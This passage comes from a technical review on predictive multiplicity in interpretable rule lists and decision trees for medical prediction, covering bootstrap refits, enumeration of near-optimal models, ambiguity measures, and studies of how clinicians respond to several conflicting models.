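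All the falling lists put her chance of survival above 60%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They agree partly because they leave out the information that makes the Bayesian lists disagree. The survival rate in a falling list has to fall from line to line, so a rule that picks out older patients with a comorbidity as likely to die cannot come before the rules that favour her. Charlton and colleagues point out that their falling lists only use rules that favour survival. Patients who match none of these rules go to the default, which covers about half of the training set in every list and has a survival rate of 26% to 30%.

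### Whether the five lists are equally good

We could learn little from the traced patient if the lists that give her a low chance of survival were less accurate than the others. Charlton and colleagues report only the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the 15 fits: 75.8% and 2.8 points for the Bayesian lists, and 78.2% and 2.1 points for the falling lists.

Those standard deviations don't suggest large differences in quality between the lists. Each list was tested on about 204 held-out patients, and the measured accuracy of a list with a true accuracy of 75.8% would vary by about 3.0 points between groups of that size by chance alone. But a gap of two or three points between the lists could easily go unnoticed, so they may not be equally good. To find out, an analyst would have to score all five lists on the same group of patients, none of whom had been used to learn any of the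 lists.

Equally accurate lists can also disagree about many patients. If two yes-or-no lists each misclassify 24% of the same group of patients, they can disagree about up to 48% of the group. Charlton and colleagues consider the instability of their lists especially problematic with so few patients.

### A bootstrap check for a new list

Someone fitting a new list can use the resampling that Riley and colleagues recommend to look for unstable predictions before anyone relies on it. For a rule list, the steps are:

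1. Fit a list to all the patients in the usual way.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and repeat the whole procedure on it with a new seed, including the division of age into groups and the mining of antecedents.
3. Apply the new list to the original patients and record each patient's risk.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. For each patient, calculate the average change from the risk in the original list and the share of refits that cross the treatment threshold.

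Letham and colleagues' learner took about 21 minutes per fold of the stroke data on one processor core. At that speed, 200 refits would take about three days, but they can run in parallel on separate machines.

The results are most useful when reported patient by patient. If the four other Bayesian tumour lists are treated as bootstrap refits, the average change from list 1 is 48 percentage points for the woman of 70, two points for the man of 78, and less than a tenth of a point for the man of 30. An average over all patients could be reassuringly small if few of them were like her. If the clinic's threshold were a 50% chance of survival, six of the ten pairs of Bayesian lists would put her on opposite sides of it, the most possible with five lists.

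Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, used the bootstrap on a much larger scale. They fitted a random forest to each of 100 bootstrap samples of questionnaires from 34,646 adults, who were recruited through a Brazilian research laboratory's social media pages. For each forest, they plotted how the average predicted risk changed with age, in groups defined by sex, education and whether it was a weekday. The effects of age, sex and education were consistent across the forests, and the predicted risk was highest in the early morning.

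Plots of averages can be stable even when individual predictions are not. In the invented data set of 200 patients, "if A" and "if B" give the same average risk but opposite predictions for 20 people. Cavus and colleagues state that their bands do not measure uncertainty about individuals.

They also call the 100 forests a "bootstrap Rashomon set". A Rashomon set usually means all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. A bootstrap collects only the models that were best in at least one resample, so it can leave out models that are good enough to use.

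CORELS proves that its list is optimal for each training set, so if its lists change from fold to fold, a poor search cannot be the reason. Angelino and colleagues evaluated it by ten-fold cross-validation on reoffending data covering about 6,900 people. Suppose two lists of equal length disagree about 345 of these people, and the better list is right about 175 of them and the other about 170. The second list makes only five more errors, and it would come first in about one fold in five and in 38% of bootstrap samples.

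Now suppose the better list is right about 197 of the 345 and the other about 148. The second list then makes 49 more errors, so its accuracy is 0.7 percentage points lower. It would practically never come first in a fold, and would come first in only about one bootstrap sample in 260. Ten folds would therefore not reveal this list, and 100 bootstrap samples would have only about a one-in-three chance of doing so, even though an analyst might gladly accept the lower accuracy for rules that doctors find easier to check.

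## Listing every near-optimal rule list and counting conflicting predictions

Refitting to bootstrap samples can miss good decision trees as well as good rule lists. On four large data sets, Heile and colleagues refitted a fast tree learner to bootstrap samples for as long as their own search had taken, but found few or none of the good trees this way. The alternative is to set a limit on the error and list every model within it.

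### What fixes the size of the set

The Rashomon set, or near-optimal set, contains every allowed list whose error is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a reference list $d_0$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, d \in \mathcal{H} : \ell(d) \le \ell(d_0) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the share of training patients that list *d* misclassifies, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the collection of lists the analyst allows. Mata and colleagues use the list that CORELS certifies as optimal as the reference. CORELS adds a penalty for each rule, but this definition doesn't, so the near-optimal set can include longer lists that CORELS would never return.

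Suppose that in the invented data set of 200 patients, the only antecedents are A and B, a list may have up to two rules and a default, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The best list makes 34 errors, so the limit is 36 errors, and five lists fall within it.

| List | Errors | Patients classified differently from "if A" |
|---|---|---|
| If A, yes; else no | 34 | 0 |
| If B, yes; else no | 34 | 20 |
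| If A, yes; else if B, no; else no | 34 | 0 |
| If B, yes; else if A, no; else no | 34 | 20 |
| If A, yes; else if B, yes; else no | 36 | 10 |

With a tolerance of half a point, the last list is excluded. With a maximum of one rule, only the first two remain. A larger vocabulary of antecedents usually adds lists, but it can also remove some by improving the best list, which sets the error limit. For example, if the analyst also allows the antecedent "A and B", the best list makes 32 errors and the limit falls to 34, which again excludes the last list.

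The third and fourth lists are rewordings of the first two, because their second rule makes the same prediction as the default. The five lists therefore represent only three different models.

A tolerance can also be relative. Researchers who enumerate trees usually accept every tree whose penalised error is within a few per cent of the best. If the best score is 0.20, a relative tolerance of 3% accepts scores up to 0.206, which is much stricter than an absolute tolerance of three percentage points.

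### How CorelsEnum works

CorelsEnum, the algorithm of Mata and colleagues, modifies CORELS so that it outputs every list within the limit. It builds lists from the top down, starting from an empty list, and repeats the same steps for each unfinished one:

1. Add a default of "yes", then a default of "no", and output each finished list whose error is within the limit.
2. Stop if the list has reached the maximum length.
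3. Otherwise, add each unused antecedent in turn, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
4. For each extended list, count the errors among the patients its rules have captured so far. If these alone exceed the limit, discard the list and all its continuations. If not, return to step 1 with the extended list.

The search follows one branch to its end before it starts the next, so it needs to keep only the current branch in memory, however many lists it outputs.

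In the invented data, the opening rule "if A, no" makes 34 errors, which is within the limit of 36, so CorelsEnum has to explore it. Ending the list there exceeds the limit with either default prediction. Adding "else if B, no" raises the errors among captured patients to 38, and adding "else if B, yes" raises them to 40, so CorelsEnum discards both. After finding a list with 34 errors, CORELS could have discarded "if A, no" without exploring it, because it only looks for a better list. CorelsEnum has to find every list within the limit, so it discards fewer partial lists.

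The algorithm also skips rules that would capture too few people. If neighbouring rules give the same answer, their order doesn't affect any prediction, so the algorithm keeps only one order. The table therefore includes "if A, yes; else if B, yes" but not the version with B first.

This last shortcut works only for lists that predict yes or no. If the lists predicted risks, the version with A first would give 68% to everyone with A and 40% to patients with only B. The version with B first would swap these risks, so a patient with only A would get 40% instead of 68%. An enumeration of lists like those of Letham and colleagues would therefore have to keep both orders and use a different measure of error that compares predicted risks with outcomes.

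### The reoffending experiment

Mata and colleagues ran a small test of CorelsEnum on COMPAS, a non-clinical data set of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They used 6,489 training cases and 64 antecedents, each of which applied to at least half of the people who reoffended. The maximum list length was three, counting the default, so the longest lists had only two rules before it.

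They compared it with Hara and Ishihata's 2018 method, which returns the best *K* lists in order. That method first runs CORELS to find the best list. Then, for each antecedent in that list, it runs CORELS again with only that antecedent removed from the vocabulary. It takes the best of the resulting lists, repeats the process with that list's antecedents, and continues until it has *K* lists.

| | Top-K method | CorelsEnum |
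|---|---|---|
| Lists found | 40 | 23,354 |
| Time in seconds | 6,021 | 1,058 |
| Memory in megabytes | 209 | 202 |

The comparison slightly favors CorelsEnum. Mata and colleagues describe this older method as returning at most one list for each set of antecedents. Only 2,081 sets of two or fewer antecedents can be formed from 64, so CorelsEnum could never have returned 23,354 lists. It also returns the best lists first, which is enough for someone who wants only a few, and Mata and colleagues acknowledge that it could be much faster on data where CORELS can discard most lists early.

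The 23,354 lists also include inaccurate ones, because this run had no limit on the error. CorelsEnum returned nearly all the distinct lists its other settings allowed. With 64 antecedents and at most two rules, about 32,500 lists are possible. Keeping one order wherever order doesn't matter leaves about 24,450, and the requirement that each rule capture enough people probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

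A run of this kind would be far slower on the stroke data. With 2,200 antecedents there are about 39 million lists of two rules and a default, and checking them against 10,070 patients at the speed of the COMPAS run would take about three weeks. Each additional rule would multiply the time by about 4,400. The search could be faster than this, because a strict limit would let the algorithm discard many lists early and Mata and colleagues' program was written in Python, which is slow. But the stroke lists had six rules, and no plausible speed-up would make an exhaustive search of six-rule lists practical with so many antecedents.

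### When the tolerance lets in useless lists

The number of COMPAS lists in the set roughly doubled, from 5,679 to 11,446, when the tolerance rose from nine percentage points to ten. The reference list misclassified 34.8% of the training cases. A constant prediction that nobody will reoffend misclassified 44.8%, which is ten points more.

About 2,000 of the added lists probably predict "no" on every line. There are 2,081 ways to choose up to two antecedents from 64, and if every line predicts "no", each choice gives the same constant prediction. These lists have the same error, so they all enter the set at the same tolerance. Other lists predict "yes" only for a few people, or for a group in which about half reoffend, so their error is also close to that of the constant prediction.

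An analyst should therefore calculate the error of the constant prediction before choosing a tolerance. For a rare outcome, it may be very close to the lowest error. In the printed stroke list, only the top line has a risk above 50%, with about 220 strokes among its 370 patients. Predicting stroke on that line and no stroke everywhere else would make about 70 fewer errors than predicting no stroke for everyone, a difference of 0.7% of the training patients. A tolerance of one percentage point around that list would include the constant prediction, along with a huge number of lists that predict no stroke on every line.

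The set would exclude the constant prediction if it were based on AUC, on the fit of the predicted risks, or on an error measure that weights a missed stroke more heavily than a false alarm.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Once the set is complete, an analyst can count how many people's predictions depend on the choice of list. Mata and colleagues use two measures that Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced in 2020. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one list in the set:

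$$\alpha_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{d \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x_n) \neq d_0(x_n)\big]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that can change when a single other list replaces the reference:

$$\delta_\varepsilon = \max_{d \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x_n) \neq d_0(x_n)\big]$$

The double-struck bracket equals 1 when the two lists disagree about person *n* and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy because it can use a different list for each person, while discrepancy uses one list for everybody.

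In the set of five lists above, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 10% when "if A" is the reference, because switching to "if B" changes the predictions for all 20 disputed patients. If the reference were the last list, which predicts "yes" for anyone with A or B, ambiguity would still be 10%, but discrepancy would be only 5%. Switching to "if A" would change the predictions for the ten patients with only B, switching to "if B" would change them for the ten with only A, and no list would change them for both groups. Mata and colleagues likewise found lists in the COMPAS set with a lower discrepancy than the one CORELS returned.

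At a tolerance of one percentage point, the COMPAS training data had an ambiguity of 29% and a discrepancy of 11%. No single list changes more than 11% of the predictions, so it takes at least three to change 29%. The list that changes 11% disagrees with the reference about roughly 714 people but makes at most 65 more errors, so it must be right about at least 45% of them. The reference is therefore right about at most 55%, which is only slightly better than chance.

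These figures come from lists with at most two rules and from antecedents that apply to many people. Longer lists or a larger vocabulary could raise them, because adding lists to the set never reduces the number of people affected if the reference stays the same.

One weakness of ambiguity as a summary for clinicians is that it counts a patient as affected whether one list in 10,000 disagrees with the reference or half of them do. The share of lists that disagree with the reference about each patient distinguishes these cases, provided the analyst first removes rewordings so that each model is counted only once.

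### Faster methods since 2025

Most of the recent progress has been with decision trees. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, warn that the number of near-optimal trees may exceed $10^{12}$ with only ten features and a depth of four. The first dedicated method for trees, TreeFARMS (2022), requires the user to choose a tolerance in advance and doesn't produce the trees in order of quality. If the tolerance is too high, the program may run out of time or memory, and the trees found by then may not include the best ones.

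Arslan and colleagues' algorithm produces trees in order, starting with the best. Suppose the first split divides the patients into two groups. The best two subtrees for the left group add 0.10 and 0.40 to the score, where lower is better, and the best two for the right group add 0.10 and 0.32. The best whole tree scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next best uses the second-best subtree on one side, which gives 0.42 or 0.50, so the algorithm returns the tree with 0.42 and keeps the other as a candidate. It computes further subtrees only when they are needed. The user can stop at any point and will have every tree up to the last score reached. The algorithm was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

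PRAXIS, Heile and colleagues' algorithm, is faster still but approximate. For each possible split, it uses a fast learner to grow a good subtree on each side. If the combined score is over the limit, it drops the split; otherwise, it searches both sides in the same way. Every tree it returns is within the limit, but it can miss a good tree if the fast learner does badly on a branch. In the main comparison with exact methods, it found on average at least 98% of the near-optimal trees in every data set. On data sets with up to 100 features, apart from two very large ones, it took at most 32 seconds, while Arslan and colleagues' algorithm took up to 18 hours.

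PRAXIS also has a variant for rule lists, in which at least one side of every split is a final prediction. The variant therefore drops a split only if the lower of the two sides' objective values, plus the penalty for one more prediction, exceeds the limit. Heile and colleagues proved that the result contains every near-optimal rule list of the chosen depth, as long as the fast learner always does at least as well as a constant prediction. The result also contains many trees that aren't lists, which the user has to filter out. Each split tests a single feature, so a combination such as "age over 60 and hemiplegia" can serve as one antecedent only if the analyst adds it as a feature.

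Heile and colleagues tried the variant on eight data sets. It was usually slower than ordinary PRAXIS, by up to about 60 times on seven of them and more than 700 times on the other. On three of the eight, its simplest version found no tree within 10% of the score of a quickly grown tree. This means that no rule list of that depth came within 10% either, so an analyst who compares lists with trees may find no lists in the near-optimal set.

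For falling rule lists, Babbar and colleagues wrote FRAME, a program that extends Chen and Rudin's random search. FRAME first runs that search to get a reference list, then builds many more falling lists at random and keeps each one whose score is within the tolerance. Its counts are lower bounds because random building can miss lists that qualify.

### What researchers have run on medical data

Babbar and colleagues used FRAME on several small medical data sets, with a tolerance of 0.02. The table gives the average number of falling lists found over five training splits and shows how much the vocabulary matters.

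| Data | Patients | One condition per rule | Up to two conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 297 | 11 | 1,821 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 1 | 743 |

The extra lists were no worse on held-out patients. The average error fell from 26% to 24% for heart disease and stayed at 8% for breast cancer. An analyst of the breast cancer data who allowed only single conditions would have concluded that one list was clearly the best.

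Requiring the risk to fall instead shrinks the set of near-optimal models. In the heart data, Babbar and colleagues set a limit 1% above the score of the best falling tree. Exactly one falling tree met this limit in every split, compared with an average of 1,286 trees when they dropped the requirement. But the training sets had only about 238 patients, so 1% of the score amounts to less than one misclassified patient. Finding one falling tree therefore means only that no other scored almost exactly as well.

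They also present a case study predicting death in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. From one set of near-optimal falling trees, they took the best tree with each number of branches. Although all these trees were near-optimal on the training data, the tree with no branches, which is a falling rule list, was 66% accurate on held-out patients, while the others were 69% to 71% accurate. An analyst should therefore check the members of a set on held-out patients before treating them as interchangeable.

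The original data had 3,148 deaths and 27,090 survivors. Babbar and colleagues discarded most of the survivors to make the groups equal, so the printed risks overstate the risk among all the patients. A printed risk of 50% corresponds to about 10% among all the patients, and 80% corresponds to about 32%. Splitting continuous measurements into yes-or-no features also lowered the accuracy of XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many trees, from 78% to 73%. That loss is as large as the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four trees.

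Heile and colleagues included heart disease and diabetes data. On 253,680 diabetes records, PRAXIS took less than a second, while the two exact methods took about 9 and 11 minutes. In one comparison of set sizes, the diabetes set contained a single tree and the set for 297 heart patients contained about $3 \times 10^{14}$. A set of one can also arise when no tree improves on a constant prediction by enough to justify its extra size, so it is not necessarily a good result.

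PRAXIS also showed a weakness on the heart data. With smaller penalties on tree size, it found an average of 90% of the trees within 1% of the best score, with a standard deviation of 0.316 across resamples. Nine complete successes and one total failure would give those figures. Someone who relies on PRAXIS for a small clinical data set should therefore run it more than once, with different settings.

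None of these experiments used a vocabulary like that of the stroke data, with thousands of antecedents mined from diagnoses and prescriptions.

### Which features the set needs

A doctor can't read 1,821 lists, so an analyst has to summarise them, most simply by reporting the share of lists that use each feature. A feature that appears in every list is essential for this level of accuracy, given the vocabulary and the maximum length, while one that appears in only a few is optional.

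The five lists from the invented data show two ways such counts can mislead. Feature A appears in four of the five, but in one of those, "if B, yes; else if A, no; else no", the rule for A has no effect. Merging the lists that make identical predictions leaves three models: "A", "B", and "A or B". Each feature appears in two of the three, so both look optional, even though every model uses at least one of them.

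But A and B are proxies for the same illness, and all three models use one or the other, so the illness is essential even though neither code is. The problem gets worse with more codes. If six interchangeable codes record an illness and each near-optimal list uses one of them, each code appears in about a sixth of the lists, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the illness hardly matters.

The remedy is to group the codes before counting. In the stroke data, an analyst could put hemiplegia, cerebrovascular disorder and transient ischaemic attack into one group called "signs of an earlier stroke" and count the lists that use any of them. A clinician should help choose the groups, because two codes can be closely correlated without referring to the same illness.

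A direct test is to remove the whole group and repeat the search. Without A and B, the only prediction left in the invented data is "no" for everyone, which makes 52 errors, far over the limit of 36. If the analyst removes only A, "if B" is just as good as before.

The share of lists that include an illness also depends on how the database records it. If one illness has six codes and another has one, lists with the first will outnumber lists with the second even if the two predict equally well. A feature's share of the lists is therefore not the probability that the feature matters.

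Other summaries measure how much each model relies on a feature, rather than whether the feature appears. Heile and colleagues calculated one of these, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, for two non-medical data sets, grouping all the cut-offs of each continuous feature, such as "over 60" and "over 70" for age. They did this twice for each data set, once with many cut-offs and once with few. Whether a feature had any importance differed between the two versions for 35 of 157 features in one data set and 38 of 127 in the other. Some features mattered only with more cut-offs, and others only with fewer. Even when every near-optimal model is included, the features that appear to matter can therefore depend on how the analyst divides age or blood pressure.

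### Two meanings of "equally good"

The near-optimal set includes every rule list whose loss of accuracy the analyst considers negligible. The posterior samples from Bayesian Rule Lists also contain many good lists, but the posterior weights each list by how probable it is given the data and the prior.

The two can differ greatly in large data sets. Suppose a list's yes-or-no predictions are wrong at random at its observed error rate. With 200 patients, a gap of one percentage point could mean 36 errors instead of 34, and the outcomes are about 22 times less probable under the weaker list. A sampler would still visit that list occasionally. With the 6,489 COMPAS cases, the same gap means 65 more errors, and the outcomes are about $10^{17}$ times less probable. A sampler would practically never visit the weaker list, although it predicts correctly for 64.2% of people, compared with 65.2% for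 the better one.

In very small data sets, the posterior can give weight to lists that the tolerance excludes. With 50 patients, one error is two percentage points, so a tolerance of one point admits only lists that tie with the best one. Under the same assumption, a list with nine errors instead of eight makes the outcomes only about five times less probable, so the posterior would still give it some weight.

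The posterior is better for estimating a patient's risk, because it gives little weight to lists that fit the data poorly. The near-optimal set is better for finding out whether a clinic could replace a rule it dislikes, such as one that needs an expensive test, without losing more accuracy than it can accept. A posterior from a large data set would give little weight to most of those alternatives. An ambiguity of 29% therefore means that 29% of people would get a different prediction under some list that the analyst is willing to use, not that their risk is uncertain.

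Grouping codes that are proxies for the same illness matters for both enumeration and sampling, because the illness's posterior probability is divided among its codes in much the same way as its share of lists. Exact enumeration finds every tied list, while a sampler can get stuck and miss some, but enumeration is feasible only for short lists and small vocabularies.

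## Whether several lists help or confuse clinicians

The set of near-optimal lists can be far too large for a doctor to read, so an analyst must decide whether to show one list, a few, or a summary of them all. The choice depends partly on whether the doctor wants to understand how the model reached its prediction or what drives the patient's illness.

### Understanding the prediction or the illness

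A rule list explains its own predictions exactly, even if many other lists fit the data, because a patient's predicted risk depends only on which rule in the list captures them.

Black-box models offer nothing comparable. Charlton and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain a random forest's prediction for one patient. Both are popular methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a black box's prediction. LIME gave some weight to the absence of a metastatic tumour, but that feature was not in SHAP's top ten. The researchers took such disagreements as a sign that these methods are unreliable.

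They also think that several good rule lists may be useful because they reveal more about how features relate. Two rule lists are separate models, and each correctly shows how it reached its own prediction, whereas LIME and SHAP gave conflicting accounts of one model. It is therefore not a double standard to accept several rule lists but object to conflicting explanations from LIME and SHAP.

That defence doesn't help a doctor who wants to learn about the illness, since an equally good list may use heart failure in place of diabetes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* has a similar example from loan data. Scrambling one variable, the share of their credit limit that people have used, raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but made no difference to another readable model. The two models were similarly accurate, at 73.1% and 73.8%.

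Even a feature that appears in every good list may not influence the illness. Several of the brain tumour lists predict a high chance of survival if the surgeon removed the whole tumour. But Charlton and colleagues explain that the first treatment depends on the presumed tumour type, its location and the patient's general health. Surgeons may remove the whole tumour mostly in patients who would have done well anyway, and finding more lists would not separate the effect of the operation from the reasons for it.

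*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* recommends using readable models for prediction, and methods that don't rely on any single model for questions about variable importance and cause. On that view, a doctor loses little by seeing only one list, provided nobody presents it as an explanation of the disease.

### Why several lists might help

Letham and colleagues argue that having many good lists gives the user a choice. This argument is most convincing before a clinic has adopted a list. If the analyst already has all the good models, an expert who spots a flaw in one can look for another without that flaw, instead of waiting for a refit. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* calls the usual cycle of complaints and refits the "interaction bottleneck".

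Experts can improve a model they can read. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Cynthia Rudin recalls predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could comment on the simpler models, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data. The engineers did not have a full set of alternative models, though, so the example is better evidence for using readable models than for showing experts many of them.

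For the second kind of understanding, Charlton and colleagues suggest that agreement between models about which features matter may be more valuable to a clinician than slightly higher accuracy. In their study, comparing models raised a useful doubt about one feature, the patient's sex. Only the rule lists used it, which surprised them, and they suspect that sex matters less across all brain tumours than within particular types. A reader who saw only the list containing "complete resection and female" would have had little reason to question that rule. Agreement between the models makes it less likely that a feature reflects one learner's arbitrary choice, but it can't rule out a peculiarity of the patients, because all the models learned from the same 1,018 people.

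A second list can also serve as a warning against relying on one explanation. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun discuss a case with an ambiguity of 44%, meaning that for 44% of people, an analyst could produce one explanation for the prediction and another for its opposite. They argue that evidence of this conflict would protect readers against "unwarranted rationalization", since almost any explanation can sound convincing on its own.

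*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical prediction, argues that patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. This is a good reason to tell people that the models disagree, although it doesn't require a doctor to read every model.

Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues compare a set of models to "many simultaneous expert advisors" in *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*. For rule lists, the comparison slightly overstates the value of having several. A second medical opinion is valuable partly because the second doctor has treated other patients, whereas rule lists learned from one database are all based on the same patients.

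### Why they might not

Breiman wrote that each of several equally good models "tells a different story about which variables are important", and later critics add that nobody can rely on an explanation that an equally good model contradicts. This is a sound objection to learning about the illness from a single list, but it hardly counts against showing doctors several, because the contradiction exists whether or not they see it.

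The practical objections are stronger. Luyten and colleagues warn that conflicting results can confuse users and erode their trust, and that exploring a whole set of models is daunting even for experts. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* argues instead that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if the models are well organised. Both papers are position papers, and neither reports a test with users.

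Several lists also let clinicians pick the one they already agree with. In the late 1970s, Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree for delays in criminal cases. One of its splits separated a district with longer delays, and he deliberately didn't comment on it. On the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree showed only that the district had longer delays, and the judge supplied the reason. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians wanted the model to match their own judgement before they would rely on it, and one explained their trust by saying, "Everything fits with my own clinical judgment".

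When two yes-or-no lists disagree about a patient, one of them always agrees with the doctor. A doctor who picks that one keeps their original opinion and may become more confident in it because the data seems to support it, even though they haven't learned anything. Whether keeping that opinion is a mistake depends on how accurate the doctor is. If the two lists are equally accurate, each is right about half of the patients they disagree on. A doctor who is right about 60% of those patients would do better to ignore both lists, while one who is right about only 40% would do better to follow either one.

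Doctors may not be able to tell which list is right. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that clinicians often could not reliably distinguish correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, and that their performance fell substantially when the AI was wrong. Explanations often, but not always, raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Kobylińska and colleagues for the claim that analysing diverse good models can increase trust in their output, but more trust is an improvement only if the output is reliable.

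### How well people read one list

Ordered rules are harder to read than they look, and several lists are unlikely to help a reader who struggles with one. In 2016, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec compared rule lists with decision sets, whose rules can be read in any order. People were faster and more accurate with decision sets, both at answering multiple-choice questions about the model and at describing in words who would get which prediction. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues published an experiment comparing decision tables, trees and rules. People solved problems most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables. Neither experiment tested clinicians or asked people to compare several lists for the same data.

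The order of the rules probably causes much of the difficulty, because to describe the patients a rule captures, the reader must exclude everyone who matched an earlier rule. Following one patient down a list is much easier, because the reader can stop at the first match. The five Bayesian tumour lists contain 53 rules, but tracing the 70-year-old woman through all five means reading only 26 lines. The extra work is therefore manageable for a doctor who wants each list's prediction for this patient, but finding what the lists have in common takes far more.

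### Two clinicians read the tumour lists

In the brain tumour study, two co-authors read ten lists, five from each learner, and gave their clinical opinion. Charlton and colleagues had built the models without the pair's input to limit bias, and they describe the result as "relatively informal feedback". Both readers found the combinations of features informative and in line with medical knowledge. Many of the lists relied on age, everyday functioning, tumour morphology and first treatment, and they predicted a good prognosis for patients with benign gliomas and meningiomas and a poor one for patients with metastases.

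This was a sensible check, since an absurd rule would probably have stood out. It can't show whether several lists are better than one, because no comparison group saw only one. Charlton and colleagues report no test of what the two readers understood, and no patient for whom the lists conflict. As co-authors, the readers also had a stake in the result.

Checking features against medical knowledge is also a poor way to find conflicts between lists. Old age lowers the chance of surviving a brain tumour, and complete removal of the tumour is associated with a higher chance, so an expert would approve of both rules. The lists give the 70-year-old woman opposite prognoses mainly because they differ in which rule they leave out or put first.

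### Fourteen interviews about differing explanations

No published study seems to have tested how seeing several rule lists learned from the same data affects clinicians. Three searches of arXiv and one of PubMed found none. The nearest clinical evidence is about different explanations for the same prediction.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. Eleven of them had used decision-support tools, none of which were AI-driven. The interviewers showed participants a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score.

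Each participant saw two cases in which the alert was correct, with two explanation methods for each. Each method listed the three factors that had contributed most to the alert. In the first case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other method did not list it. In the second, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

These differences did not much concern the participants as long as the alert was accurate. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Three, possibly including some of the same people, thought that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One senior doctor said that disagreement between the methods was not an issue but that information out of context could be "sufficient to make me less certain".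 The interviews were open, so when six people raised a point, the other eight didn't necessarily disagree with it.

This is mildly reassuring about lists that give a patient similar risks for different reasons. The five Bayesian tumour lists all give the man of 30 with a benign glioma about a 98% chance of surviving the year, so it hardly matters which rule captures him. We learn much less from the interviews about lists that give different risks. The response to an intensive care alert is to go and examine the patient, whatever the explanation, and 12 of the 14 interviewed described using explanations in roughly this way. But a list that predicts stroke or survival may influence treatment, and two lists can favour opposite treatments.

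The interviews also support the worry that clinicians will choose the explanation that suits what they already think. Twelve participants said they trust a tool more when it fits their own way of thinking, and one senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman and colleagues are more hopeful and think that differing explanations made clinicians examine the output more critically. Interviews about a prototype can't establish which effect is stronger in practice.

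### Opposing predictions for hotel reviews

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested opposing predictions directly, but with members of the public and a non-medical task. They asked 178 people recruited online to judge whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Everyone saw the same main model's predictions, which were wrong for eight of the reviews. One group also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction. Another group saw those words plus a second model's opposite prediction, with its own highlighted words.

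Overreliance, the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant accepted, fell from 61% with one explanation to 49% with two opposing ones. Overall accuracy was 59% and 58%, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with opposing predictions also reported the least trust in the AI.

The researchers conclude that dissent reduces overreliance without reducing accuracy, but on average it also led people to reject more correct predictions. With one explanation, people correctly judged about 3.2 of the eight reviews the main model got wrong and about 8.7 of the 12 it got right. With opposing explanations, those averages were 4.1 and 7.5, so acceptance of correct predictions fell from 73% to 62%. The second model seems to have made people more sceptical in general without making them better at spotting mistakes.

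Another group saw evidence for both answers from the main model alone. Their overreliance was 60%, about the same as in the group that saw one-sided evidence. The second model's opposite prediction therefore seems to matter, although Reingold and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could come from the wording or from which words each model highlighted.

The experiment used only reviews on which the models disagreed, which made up about 10% of the test set. A doctor using two rule lists might see them agree about nine patients before they disagreed about the tenth, and might therefore take the disagreement more seriously. The models also weren't equally accurate, at 87% and 79%. Participants had little expertise to draw on, since earlier research had found that unaided people get at most 62% of these reviews right. A neurosurgeon, by contrast, may know something about a patient that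 decides between two lists.

### Ways to show more than one list

A simple summary begins with the rules that all the lists share. For the five Bayesian tumour lists, these would be only the rules for the two benign tumours. The risk printed beside a shared rule depends on the rules above it, so the summary should instead give the survival rate among all patients who meet the rule's condition. It should also treat features that are proxies for one another as one feature.

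A more useful display for deciding about one patient would show whether the lists' predictions differ. Charlton and colleagues suggest a program in which a clinician enters the patient's details and gets a prediction with the rules behind it. With several lists, the program could show a single line when the predictions agree. For the 70-year-old woman, it could show that three lists predict a poor chance of surviving the year, mostly because of her age, and that two predict a very good one, because the surgeon removed the whole tumour. The doctor could then weigh these two facts against each other after reading a couple of lines instead of 53 rules. The display shouldn't present "three lists out of five" as a 60% chance of death, because the number of lists on each side is not a probability.

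This would give the intensive care clinicians much of what they asked for. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. It would also leave the decision with the doctor, which people seem to prefer. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers taught participants about equally good models that disagree and asked how to resolve the disagreements. Participants preferred to defer to a human expert and liked random choice least. Learning about the problem barely changed how fair they thought the system was overall.

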